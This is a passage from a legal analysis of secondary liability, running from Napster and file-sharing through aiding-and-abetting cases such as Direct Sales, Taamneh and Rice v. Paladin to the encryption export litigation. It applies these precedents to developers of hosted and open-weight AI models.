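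Under the revised order, the labels supplied the artist, the title, proof of ownership and at least one file name for each song. Napster had to search its index continually for those songs, and both sides had to look for variant spellings. Napster blocked much of the listed music, but its file-name filter could not keep up with users who renamed their files. It then switched off file transfers while it installed a filter that recognised recordings by their sound. Patel ordered Napster to keep transfers off until the new filter worked, telling the company that "the standard is, to get it down to zero".

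Napster argued that the appeals court had limited its duty to what its existing system could do. The court rejected this argument in a second ruling, *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2002), and said that Napster had to do everything feasible to block the songs on the labels' lists. By then the old service had ended. Napster settled for about $26 million and went bankrupt, according to the textbook chapter *Contributory and Vicarious Liability for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Services*, and a software company bought the name.

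### Aimster and wilful blindness

Another file-sharing service, Aimster, tried to avoid Napster's position by knowing less about what its users copied. It ran on top of instant-messaging services such as AOL's, and its server searched users' computers for the songs other users wanted. Its software encrypted everything users sent one another. John Deep, who controlled the company, argued that he could not know which songs users were copying and so lacked the knowledge that contributory infringement then required.

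Posner and two colleagues on the federal appeals court in Chicago rejected the argument in 2003. They found Deep wilfully blind, which the law treats as knowledge. Posner compared him to a drug trafficker who pretended to be busy under the bonnet of his car while others made the sale. Deep's suspicions were easy to infer from the other evidence. Aimster's tutorial used only copyrighted music in its examples of file-sharing, and Aimster's only income came from a club that charged $4.95 a month for easy access to the 40 most popular songs.

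Posner did not treat encryption as suspicious in itself. AOL was testing an encrypted version of its own messenger, and he accepted that privacy has social value. Aimster lost partly because it offered no evidence that hiding files from the company made the service more valuable or cheaper to run. It also failed to show that anyone had ever used the system lawfully. An AI company that deletes conversations to protect its business customers' confidential documents would have a much better explanation.

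The Supreme Court later set a demanding test for wilful blindness in a 2011 patent case, which Ochoa quotes. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Neither carelessness nor recklessness is enough. Since *Cox*, even proven wilful blindness should not establish contributory infringement, because it is only a substitute for knowledge, which no longer suffices. Aimster would probably still lose because of its tutorial, which Posner called an invitation to infringe.

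He had more doubt about vicarious liability and did not decide the question. Aimster could have removed the encryption and monitored its users, but Sony could also have redesigned its video recorder, and the Supreme Court had not required that.

### Programs with no index to police

The next programs had no central index. Judge Sidney Thomas (2004), not the Justice Thomas who wrote the *Cox* opinion, describes two such designs in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios, Inc. v. Grokster Ltd.* Grokster used FastTrack, which turned some users' faster computers into "supernodes". Each supernode indexed the files on the computers connected to it and answered their searches. StreamCast's Morpheus used Gnutella, an open-source system in which each computer listed only its own files and passed searches on.

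The Ninth Circuit held that neither company was vicariously liable. Both earned advertising revenue from the infringement, so the dispute was about control. Because users did not log in, the companies had no practical way to exclude anyone, and no searches or files passed through the companies' computers. If both companies had closed, their users could have continued sharing with little or no interruption.

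The studios replied that the companies could rewrite the software to block copyrighted files. Thomas answered that they were confusing the test for liability with the duties of a company that is already liable. Napster had to install a better filter because it already controlled an index, but a company without control had no duty to build it in. That rule gives developers a reason not to build controls. The Supreme Court set the judgment aside in 2005 because of evidence that the companies had encouraged infringement, and it left the question of control undecided.

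The developer of a hosted AI model has more control than Napster had, because Napster could see only file names. The developer of an open-weight model is in much the same position as StreamCast. It could have trained the model differently, but by Thomas's reasoning, being able to redesign a program does not give a developer control over the people who use it.

Decentralised file-sharing technology is older than the Napster rulings. In 1999, before the labels sued Napster, Ian Clarke, then a student in Edinburgh, described Freenet as a network that would resist censorship. Gnutella appeared in March 2000, after the lawsuit began but almost a year before the Ninth Circuit ruled. Legal risk may still have encouraged the move to decentralised design. Ochoa says that Grokster and StreamCast were trying to avoid Napster's fate, and Parker's note shows that people in the business were thinking about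 legal exposure early on.

Cost and resilience were also good reasons to decentralise. A central index needs servers that can handle every search, whereas supernodes run on computers that users have already paid for, and a network without a centre can survive the loss of any one machine. Thomas thought the technology was "not simply a tool engineered to get around" the Napster decisions, because it also cut the cost of distributing films and books that anyone may copy. Morpheus started on FastTrack, which also had no central index. It moved to Gnutella because FastTrack's owners had used a software upgrade to cut off its users during a licensing dispute, not to avoid liability.

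The law therefore seems a better explanation for why companies seeking Napster's audience adopted these designs than for why programmers invented them.

The designs did not save the companies. Grokster closed in November 2005, a few months after the Supreme Court's decision, and StreamCast later went bankrupt. LimeWire, a popular program that used Gnutella, lasted until 2010, when Judge Kimba Wood of the federal court in New York held the company liable for inducing infringement and ordered it to disable the program's searching and sharing. LimeWire settled with the record labels for $105 million the following year. Wood also refused to dismiss the vicarious liability claim, partly because LimeWire could have filtered what its users shared. Her view of control was broader than Thomas's, so an open-weight developer cannot be certain that every court would follow him.

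The networks kept running after the companies behind the programs had shut down. Within weeks of the order against LimeWire, an altered version of its program was circulating without the company's involvement, and other Gnutella programs still worked. Many people had already moved to BitTorrent, which Bram Cohen designed in 2001 to spread the work of distributing large files among the people downloading them. In 2013 and 2014, the period covered by the *Cox* case, file-sharing between users still made up 13 per cent of the traffic on Cox's network.

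A FindLaw commentary on the Napster ruling called this kind of file-sharing "unstoppable" and predicted that copyright owners would be left with only individual users to sue, which would badly damage their reputation. The labels sued thousands of users from 2003 onwards, then largely gave up. They also sued internet service providers, a target the commentary had missed.

### Why Cox's flat fee mattered

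Cox could close accounts, so the labels could argue that it controlled its subscribers. The Fourth Circuit, which hears appeals from Virginia, did not need to decide whether that was enough, because it found that Cox did not profit directly from the infringement. Subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed.

The labels argued that Cox had kept repeat infringers as customers to keep their fees. One paid $317 a month, according to *Internet Access Providers Can Be Contributorily Liable for Subscribers' Infringements*. The court replied that a provider loses money whenever it closes an account, so those fees showed only that Cox profited from selling internet access. The labels also had evidence that subscribers with 20 or more notices paid higher fees for heavier use. The court was not persuaded, because those households might have wanted faster connections for lawful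 streaming or video games, or because many people lived there.

A flat fee can still count as a direct profit if infringement attracts or keeps customers. The Fourth Circuit contrasted Napster, whose users came for the pirated music, with AOL, which gave subscribers access to a forum containing infringing copies. Nobody could show that people had joined AOL for those copies or left when AOL blocked them.

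The labels asked the Supreme Court to adopt a broader test, under which a company would be liable if it expected to make money from the business in which the infringement took place. The history of the Copyright Act gave them some support. According to a 1976 congressional report that Ochoa quotes, a venue owner could be liable if it received a "direct or indirect benefit" from an infringing performance. Government lawyers Sauer, Roth and colleagues (2025) argued in their *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* that the Fourth Circuit was right and that no other appeals court disagreed. The Supreme Court declined to hear the labels' appeal in June 2025, so its later decision in *Cox* does not change the law on vicarious liability.

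The ruling helps the many AI developers that sell flat monthly subscriptions. A film studio suing the developer of an image generator would need evidence that customers subscribed, or chose a more expensive plan, because they could make pictures of the studio's characters. That evidence might come from advertisements, customer surveys, or a surge in cancellations after the developer blocked those characters.

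Usage-based pricing is legally riskier than flat pricing. Developers commonly charge businesses by the amount of text a model reads and writes, so a request that produces an infringing copy adds to the bill. That resembles the percentage the department store took on every record, lawful or bootleg. The developer could answer that the customer was paying for computing and would have spent the same amount on something lawful. Cox could not link any payment to a particular song, so it could have made this argument more convincingly than a company that charges for each request. The distinction has little to do with safety, because switching to flat pricing would reduce a developer's legal risk without preventing any infringement.

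### The 1998 safe harbour

Requiring every online service to police its users as thoroughly as Napster had to would have been very hard on companies that carry or store other people's material. Congress had already limited their liability in 1998 with section 512 of the Copyright Act, which protects four activities: providing internet connections, making temporary copies to speed up access, storing material for users, and linking to material elsewhere. A service that meets the section's conditions does not have to pay damages for its users' infringement, even if it would otherwise be contributorily or vicariously liable.

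The best-known condition is notice and takedown. A copyright owner sends a notice that identifies the work and the infringing copy, and a service that stores the copy must promptly remove it or block access to it. The user can send a counter-notice, after which the service generally restores the material in 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. Services risk more by ignoring a valid notice than by honouring an invalid one, so they sometimes remove lawful material. The procedure does not apply to companies like Cox that only provide connections, because they store nothing to take down.

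Cox lost its protection because it lacked a working policy on repeat infringers, which all four kinds of service must have to be protected. Aimster failed this requirement too, since Posner found that it had invited repeat infringers and shown them how to infringe.

Section 512 does not require a service to monitor its users or look for infringement. A company that stores files must act if it actually knows of infringing material or is aware of facts that make the infringement apparent. Ochoa explains that courts require awareness of specific material. Otherwise, services would have to look for it.

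The company also loses protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. This condition closely resembles the test for vicarious liability. Read literally, it would make little sense, because every service that can take down a file has some control over it. Courts have therefore required "something more" than the power to remove material. Under that reading, a video site can keep its protection by deleting films when their owners complain, without having to search every upload as Napster had to search its index.

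The Section 512 safe harbour probably offers little protection to a chatbot developer whose model generates an infringing passage, because the model produces the text itself rather than storing or linking to something a user posted. A website that hosts open-weight models uploaded by users has a better claim to the safe harbour if a copyright owner objects to one of the files. The safe harbour covers only copyright claims, so it would not help a company sued over an injury.

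## When supplying a tool counts as aiding a crime

Copyright law doesn't cover injuries or deaths, so a victim who wants to hold a tool's supplier liable for what a user did with it usually has to prove aiding and abetting. It is often easy to show that the supplier helped, but much harder to prove that the supplier wanted the wrong to succeed, since a merchant may sell to criminals simply because he sells to everybody.

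### Sugar and morphine

In the late 1930s federal prosecutors charged 68 people with conspiring to run 22 illegal stills around Utica, New York. Five of the people the jury convicted were suppliers who had sold sugar, yeast and cans, some of which ended up at the stills. The evidence of what they knew was patchy. Sugar sales had risen while the stills were running, witnesses had seen some of the suppliers talking to distillers, and one supplier had refused a customer credit because "your business is too risky". An appeals court threw out all five convictions, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in *United States v. Falcone* (1940).

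The decision is narrow. Conspiracy requires an agreement, and the Court held that people who do not know of a conspiracy cannot have joined it. A supplier might have known that a customer ran a still but not that he was working with others. The appeals court had gone further, saying that a seller of innocent goods does not become an accomplice merely by knowing that the buyer will use them in a crime. The Supreme Court did not decide that point.

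Three years later the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of Direct Sales, a mail-order drug wholesaler in Buffalo. The company had sold morphine to John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. Tate passed it on to addicts and dealers. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. By late 1939 Tate was receiving 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, enough for 400 average doses every day.

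Direct Sales had encouraged large orders. It offered 50 per cent discounts on narcotics and listed morphine in lots of up to 5,000 tablets, while many competitors stopped at 100. In 1936 the Bureau of Narcotics warned the company that convicted doctors were using it as a source, and explained how little morphine an ordinary doctor ordered. Direct Sales dropped the 5,000-tablet lots but kept selling to Tate, 1,000 tablets at a time. It once enclosed a red sticker suggesting he anticipate his future needs and take advantage of the discounts. Doctors could choose from more than 1,350 wholesalers, yet about 27 per cent of the 204 doctors convicted of narcotics offences were customers of Direct Sales.

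The justices attributed the different result partly to the goods. Anyone could buy sugar, and a large order might mean only that a grocer had many customers. Morphine was legal only within a system of registered buyers and official order forms, so a country doctor had few innocent reasons to buy it by the thousand. The Court compared ordinary goods to toy pistols and hunting rifles, and morphine to machine guns, whose usual private buyers were gangsters. An unusual sales pattern can therefore be conclusive evidence of knowledge when the product is restricted, but otherwise it only justifies suspicion.

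Even clear knowledge of Tate's illegal trade would not have been enough to convict Direct Sales without intent. The jury could infer intent because the company used discounts and sales pressure, which do little to create lawful demand for morphine, and because it knew that its profits from Tate depended on his illegal trade. In a footnote, the Court accepted that a seller might escape a conspiracy charge even after a long series of sales to a buyer it knew was breaking the law, provided it did nothing to stimulate those sales.

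Selling a subscription to a general-purpose AI model is more like selling sugar than selling morphine, because heavy use has many innocent explanations. Supplying a model that was built to design viruses and is available only to approved laboratories would be more like selling morphine.

### Twitter and the nightclub attack

On 1 January 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul, and the Islamic State (ISIS) claimed the attack. Relatives of one victim sued Facebook, Google and Twitter in the United States, in a case described in *How Civil Aiding and Abetting Liability for Terrorist Activities Applies* (Parr, 2024). The relatives said the companies had known for years that ISIS was using their platforms, had recommended its material to users through their algorithms, and had profited from advertising.

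The family relied on a 2016 statute that lets victims of international terrorism sue anyone who aids and abets it by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". Claimants have used the same theory against banks, drug companies, energy companies and media outlets, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2023).

Congress told courts to take their approach from *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 case about a burglar's partner who kept the accounts and typed the letters for his trade in stolen goods. When he killed a householder during a burglary, the court held her liable for the death, although she was elsewhere and knew of no plan to kill anyone. A claimant must prove that the main wrongdoer caused an injury, that the defendant was generally aware of playing a part in something unlawful, and that the defendant knowingly and substantially helped. To decide whether help was substantial, courts consider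 six factors: the nature of the wrong, the amount of help, how long it lasted, and the defendant's presence, relationship with the wrongdoer, and state of mind.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) the Supreme Court accepted that the companies were generally aware of ISIS's presence on their platforms, but unanimously rejected the claim that they had knowingly and substantially helped with the attack. Parr explains that the Court assessed knowledge and help together, on a sliding scale. The less a defendant helped, the more it must have known before a court can treat it as a willing participant, while direct and extraordinary help makes it easier to infer that the defendant knew what it was doing. A court will readily infer that a driver who waits outside a bank with the engine running knew about the robbery, because he helped so much. A claimant suing the garage that sold the driver petrol that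 morning would need strong proof of what the garage knew, because it helped very little.

The technology companies were low on both scales. The family did not allege that the gunman had used social media at all, let alone to plan the attack. They argued that helping ISIS in general was enough, but the Court required help with the attack itself. A defendant need not know every detail of the plan. As Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* puts it, quoting the opinion, assisting a "transcendent 'enterprise'" is not enough.

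The Court did not regard the recommendation algorithms as active help, because they matched ISIS's material with interested users much as they matched cooking videos with people interested in cooking. It found no sign that the companies had given ISIS special treatment or encouragement. It described their relationship with ISIS as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent", like that with their more than a billion other users.

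The family also complained that the companies had removed too few ISIS accounts. The Court answered that failing to act seldom counts as aiding unless the defendant had an independent legal duty to act, and that the family had identified none. It added that even a duty would not have been enough here, because the companies' inaction was too remote from the attack. A separate claim against Google, for sharing advertising revenue with ISIS, failed because the family had not said how much money was involved.

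Parr concludes that only extraordinary facts would make a social media company liable for a terrorist attack overseas. That seems right for a company whose only connection with the attacker is an open platform. The decision is less helpful to a company that knew about a particular plan, because under *Taamneh* strong knowledge can make up for modest help. Justice Jackson wrote separately that the ruling was narrow and that its principles might not apply in other contexts, though Justice Sotomayor later drew on it in *Cox*.

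### The gun makers' immunity

By the late 1990s, many cities and victims were suing gun makers, accusing them of selling in ways that let guns reach criminals. Congress responded in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA), which bars most civil suits against makers and sellers over the criminal misuse of their guns.

The Act still allows suits against dealers for negligent entrustment. It also allows suits over defective designs, unless the gun was fired in a deliberate crime. The Act treats such a crime as the sole proximate cause of the harm, so the victim cannot argue that a safer gun would have prevented it. No comparable statute protects the makers of most other products from that argument.

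The most litigated exception applies when a company "knowingly violated a State or Federal statute applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns and the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. Lawyers call it the predicate exception because the claimant must first identify an underlying, or predicate, violation.

Mexico used this exception to sue seven American manufacturers over guns that reached its drug cartels. The Federalist Society's *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* reports that Mexico sought billions of dollars in damages. Mexico argued that some American dealers illegally sold guns to traffickers, and that the manufacturers broke the law by aiding those sales. An appeals court let part of the suit proceed. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed, in an opinion by Justice Elena Kagan that The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit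 Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces at length.

Mexico mainly alleged that the manufacturers knowingly supplied rogue dealers. Kagan had little doubt that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not named the dealers or identified any particular illegal sale. A claimant who alleges help with a whole category of crimes has to show that the help was "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". The manufacturers also sold to independent distributors, who then sold to dealers, and Mexico gave no reason to think the manufacturers paid attention to individual dealers. By Mexico's own account, they supplied honest and dishonest dealers on equal terms. Direct Sales, by contrast, had given Tate special discounts for his largest orders.

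Mexico also said the manufacturers could have controlled their distributors more tightly. Kagan accepted that the manufacturers could have done more to find and cut off the rogue dealers, but said Mexico's complaint was close to the one that Twitter should have removed more ISIS accounts.

Mexico's remaining allegations concerned design and marketing: it objected to military-style rifles, to guns with Spanish names or images from Mexican history, and to serial numbers that criminals could remove. Kagan replied that the AR-15 is the most popular rifle in the United States, and that the Spanish names might appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans as well as to cartels. Federal law did not require tamper-proof serial numbers, and leaving them out did not show that the manufacturers had joined in anyone's crime. This reasoning makes it difficult to prove aiding from a missing safeguard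 alone, in a gun or any other lawful product.

The Volokh Conspiracy points out that PLCAA prevented Mexico from winning on negligence alone, so the Court did not consider whether the manufacturers acted with reasonable care. The Court also did not decide whether their conduct was a proximate cause of the cartels' violence, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*.

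Two justices suggested further limits on the exception. Justice Clarence Thomas thought it might apply only after a court has found the company guilty or liable for the underlying violation. That would block many suits, because victims would have to wait for a prosecutor or regulator to act first. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson emphasised that Congress wanted legislatures to set the rules for gun companies, and that Mexico was challenging industry practices that no legislature had banned.

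### Sandy Hook and the state laws

Families from Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut had more success with the predicate exception. They accused the gun maker of breaking the law through its own advertising, so they did not need to prove that it had helped anyone else break the law.

In December 2012, a 20-year-old man killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School with a Bushmaster rifle that his mother had bought legally. The families of nine victims sued Remington, the manufacturer, under Connecticut's unfair trade practices law. They argued that Remington had marketed a military-style weapon to civilians by glorifying its use in combat. One advertisement read, "Forces of opposition, bow down."

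Remington argued that the predicate exception covered only statutes written specifically for guns. In 2019 the Connecticut Supreme Court disagreed, four to three. It held that a general law against unfair marketing is "applicable" to the marketing of guns, and let the families' marketing claim proceed. It rejected their other main theory, that selling such a rifle to civilians was itself negligent entrustment. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Remington's appeal. Remington had gone bankrupt by the time the case settled in February 2022, and its insurers agreed to pay $73 million.

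Because the case settled, the families never had to prove to a jury that the advertisements influenced the killer, which would probably have been the hardest part of their case. The settlement shows that insurers were willing to pay a great deal to avoid the risk of a trial, but it did not establish that the marketing was illegal or caused the shooting.

Federal appeals courts had earlier read the exception more narrowly. In 2008 the court in New York refused to let the city rely on a general public nuisance law, and in 2009 the Ninth Circuit refused to accept California's general negligence and nuisance law. Both courts left more room for statutes that deal directly with the gun trade. New York passed such a statute in 2021. It requires gun companies to use reasonable controls to keep their products from criminals, and lets victims and officials sue those that do not. New Jersey, California,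 Illinois and several other states followed with their own laws.

The gun industry's trade association has so far failed to get the New York and New Jersey laws struck down. In 2023 a federal appeals court dismissed its challenge to New Jersey's law as premature, because the state had not yet enforced it. In July 2025 another appeals court upheld New York's law, rejecting the argument that PLCAA displaced it entirely. Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed with the outcome but saw the law as an attempt to get around the federal immunity. Gun companies can still argue that PLCAA bars a particular suit under either law.

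A company can break these laws by failing to take reasonable precautions, so they come close to restoring the negligence claims that Congress set out to stop. The federal exception still applies only to knowing violations, and courts have not settled what a company must know to knowingly violate a duty to be reasonable.

### A murder manual and a mushroom guide

A company that supplies information has a defence that a morphine wholesaler does not, because the First Amendment protects speech. The Fourth Circuit's *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997) is the leading decision on when that protection ends.

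In March 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, in Maryland. Horn's former husband had hired Perry in order to inherit $2 million that Trevor had received in settlement for his injuries. Perry owned *Hit Man*, a 130-page manual for contract killers, and closely followed its advice in planning the murders and covering them up. The victims' families sued the book's publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting Perry.

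Paladin wanted a ruling that the First Amendment protected it whatever its intentions. For the purposes of that argument, it agreed that it had meant to attract and assist criminals, that it had intended them to use the book to plan and commit murder for hire, and that it had assisted Perry. The trial judge ruled for Paladin, but the appeals court reversed and sent the case back for trial. The appeals court distinguished arguing in the abstract that crime is justified, which the Constitution generally protects, from teaching people how to commit a particular crime in order to help them commit it.

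Paladin later argued that it had conceded "intending" criminal use only in the sense that it knew some criminals would buy the book. The appeals court rejected this reading and added that a jury could find the stronger kind of intent even without the concession. The book said its purpose was to teach murder, encouraged readers to commit it, and had no lawful use that the judges found believable. Paladin's catalogue promised that readers would learn how to "do the job and get out without getting caught", then added "For academic study only!", which the judges thought a jury could take as sarcasm. They cited *Direct Sales* for the point that a company's marketing can show its intent.

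The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that the Supreme Court had declined to hear Paladin's appeal and that media companies feared crime novels, scientific journals and military manuals would be the next targets. The families' lawyer, Howard Siegel, called the fears exaggerated, and the appeals court's opinion largely supports him. The appeals court accepted that, for material aimed at a wide general audience, the First Amendment may bar liability when the publisher merely knew or could foresee that someone might misuse it. Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book, so no jury tested the evidence of its intent.

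In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom enthusiasts became severely ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. They sued the publisher for their own injuries under product liability and negligence, not for aiding a crime. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas and information in a book are not a product, and that a publisher has no general duty to check whether its authors are right. It later applied the same rule to car repair manuals in *Sinai v. Mitchell Books*.

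Paladin faced a trial even though its instructions worked, because it had conceded a criminal purpose. Putnam did not, although the instructions in its mushroom guide failed, because it had at most been careless. An AI developer would like courts to treat a model's answers as they treated the mushroom guide. Claimants could respond that the *Winter* judges accepted that aeronautical charts can be products, because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to do what its designers intended might be a product too.

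### When a chatbot gives the help

The suppliers in these cases provided finished goods, books or a platform for other people's words. A chatbot can write an answer for the specific plan a user describes. In *Taamneh*, the Court remarked that nobody had accused the companies of advising ISIS. A claimant whose attacker received detailed tactical advice from a chatbot can make that accusation about the software, and can argue that the answer was special treatment because the model wrote it for that user.

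The developer's best reply is that aiding depends on what the company knew and wanted. It is hard to say that the company joined in the crime if nobody there read the conversation and the same model answers every customer. The *Taamneh* decision partly supports this reply, because the Supreme Court did not treat automated recommendations as encouragement by the companies that ran them. But those algorithms only selected posts that users had written. The Court has not decided whether a company knowingly helps when its own software writes the advice.

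The reply is weaker once employees have read the conversation and understood the plan, because their knowledge is then far more specific than Twitter's was. But they may have learned of the plan only after the model gave its advice, and help given before anyone at the company knew of the plan is poor evidence that the company wished to assist it. Continuing to serve the user afterwards is better evidence, and offering that user a discount or a higher usage limit would be stronger still. Closing the account is evidence against such a wish, even if a more careful company would also have called the police.

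An open-weight developer will rarely have this problem because, unlike Direct Sales, which could count the tablets Tate ordered, it has no orders to track. Claimants would have to rely on what the developer said and did before release, particularly how it advertised the model and to whom.

Claimants may find it easier to win under state law than the Supreme Court's decisions suggest. *Taamneh* and the Mexican case both applied federal statutes, whereas most injury suits against AI developers depend on state law. Many state courts ask whether the defendant knew that someone was committing a wrong and substantially helped that person, without also requiring proof that the defendant wanted the wrong to succeed. The *Rice* judges assumed that Maryland required less intent for a civil claim than for a criminal conviction, though they thought the First Amendment might raise the standard where the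 help consisted of speech.

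## Encryption software: export licences, free speech and prosecutions

The families in *Rice* and *Taamneh* had to connect a supplier with a particular crime. But in the 1990s exporting an encryption program without permission was itself a federal offence, so the government could prosecute the program's author without showing that anyone had misused it. The best-known encryption disputes were therefore about permission to publish rather than damages for a user's crime.

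### Software on the weapons list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of its history, its main users were governments and armies. American intelligence agencies depended on reading foreign messages. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 let the president decide which goods counted as munitions and require a licence to export them. The State Department's list of munitions included encryption software alongside tanks and missiles. A department official later told a court that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers could use encryption to hide their communications. Exporting it without a licence could lead to ten years in prison.

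US officials let companies export weak encryption. An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible one, so the strength of a well-designed system depends on key length. A 40-bit key, the usual limit for mass-market exports in the early 1990s, has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many. American companies could sell stronger products at home and often made a weaker version for foreign customers.

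Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote a strong encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) and released it free in 1991. A friend put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Customs officials began a criminal investigation in 1993. In January 1996 prosecutors announced that they would not charge Zimmermann and gave no reason, so his case set no precedent. MIT Press had meanwhile printed PGP's source code as a book and sold it overseas, and the government did not stop it.

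### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with encryption programs printed at the back. Officials said the book needed no licence, but they classified a floppy disk containing the same programs as a munition. Karn sued and lost in March 1996. Judge Charles Richey held that the statute prevented him from reviewing the classification. He assumed that the programs were speech but rejected the free-speech claim, accepting that the government was regulating what the disk could do and was not trying to suppress its ideas. After the export rules changed, an appeals court sent the case back without deciding that claim.

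Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he devised an encryption method called Snuffle, which he described in an academic paper, two short computer programs and a set of English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish any of them, but dropped its objection to the paper after he sued in 1995. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel, who later heard the Napster case, became the first judge to hold that source code is speech for First Amendment purposes, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

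In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed with her by two votes to one. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. Other software must translate it into object code before a computer can run it. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to explain methods precisely, much as economists use graphs. Snuffle could not encrypt anything until somebody added a missing component. The government argued that it was controlling only the code's function, but the majority rejected the idea that "even one drop of 'direct functionality'" removes constitutional protection.

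They then turned to the licensing system. A rule that requires official permission before publication is a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard so loose that it barely limited them. They had 90 days to decide or refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. Courts could not review a refusal. The majority struck down the rules because of these defects, leaving open whether a system with clear criteria, short deadlines and prompt judicial review would survive. The government also had not tried to prove that publishing Snuffle would cause immediate and irreparable damage to the country, which might have justified a restraint.

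In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to Patel. The Clearinghouse records that Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but lost in 2003 because Patel found that he lacked standing (a sufficient legal stake in the dispute). Lawyers still cite the 1999 opinion for its reasoning, but courts do not have to follow it.

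Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department, which had taken over the licensing of such programs, told him that he could export a printed chapter containing the code but needed a licence for an electronic copy (*Junger v. Daley*, 6th Cir. 2000). The trial judge thought source code was too functional to be protected as speech. The Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and its decision remains in force. But the court did not strike down the licensing rules. It accepted that national security could outweigh a programmer's interest in publishing, and told the trial judge to consider whether Junger could challenge the newly amended rules.

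These rulings would help someone who publishes the source code of an AI training program more than someone who publishes a model's weights. The *Bernstein* majority expressly declined to rule on object code because it had no evidence that cryptographers used object code to express ideas. Like object code, weights are hard for people to read, and most people who download them do so to run the model. A developer could answer that researchers study weights to learn how models work, but would need evidence of this, just as Bernstein needed testimony from cryptographers.

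### Why the export rules changed

At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department's system for dual-use goods, but significant restrictions remained. Posting an encryption program on a website that foreigners could reach still counted as an export, and some exemptions for publicly available software did not apply to encryption. For a limited period, companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop ways for the authorities to recover users' keys.

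In January 2000 the government relaxed the rules much further. Companies could sell consumer encryption of any strength in most countries after a single technical review. Developers could post open-source encryption code if they told the government where to find it. Restrictions on dealings with sanctioned countries remained.

The lawsuits put pressure on the government to relax its export controls, but it also had other reasons to do so. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, so the controls were costing American companies sales without keeping strong encryption out of foreign hands. Short keys were also no longer secure enough for banks and online shops. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. More than half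 the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the controls.

The White House announced its new policy in September 1999, four months after the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein and two weeks before the court withdrew that decision. The timing suggests that the risk of losing in court mattered, but industry and Congress had been pressing for the change for years, so the First Amendment does not deserve all the credit.

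### No judgment over a user's crime

No reported American decision appears to have held the developer of a general-purpose encryption program liable for a crime that someone else committed with it. This is limited evidence of legal protection, because victims have rarely brought such claims to judgment. The developer of a program like PGP usually cannot see who uses it or what they hide, so under *Taamneh* a claimant would struggle to show that the developer knowingly helped with a particular attack. Causation would also be hard to prove, since the criminal could have used another program.

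*Bernstein* and *Junger* did not give developers immunity from such claims either. The government probably could not have required Paladin to submit its murder manual to a censor, yet the families in *Rice* could still take the publisher to trial. A developer of open-weight models might similarly defeat a licensing law and still face a negligence suit over the same release.

### The software that unlocked DVDs

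*Universal City Studios v. Corley*, decided by the federal appeals court in New York in 2001, showed the limits of the argument that code is speech. Film studios encrypted their DVDs so that only licensed players could show them. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, and others produced DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, posted it on the magazine's website. Eight studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 statute that also created the copyright safe harbour for online services.

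The statute bans trafficking in a tool for getting around a technical lock on copyrighted work if the tool meets any one of these conditions:

- Someone primarily designed or produced it for that purpose.
- It has only limited commercially significant uses apart from that purpose.
- The defendant markets it, or helps another person to market it, for that purpose.

Unlike the Betamax test, the statute can make a tool illegal because of its main purpose even if it has real lawful uses. Corley lost even though his side argued that people needed DeCSS to watch their own DVDs on Linux computers, for which no licensed player was then available. The studios did not have to prove that anyone had used the program to make an infringing copy.

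Judge Jon Newman accepted that computer code can be speech, including object code if a programmer can read it. But he distinguished the information DeCSS conveyed to programmers from its function when run. Congress had targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs, which Newman compared to a skeleton key opening a door. The ban therefore had to meet only intermediate scrutiny, which required it to serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, without burdening much more speech than necessary. The court upheld an order that prohibited Corley from posting the program or knowingly linking to sites that offered it.

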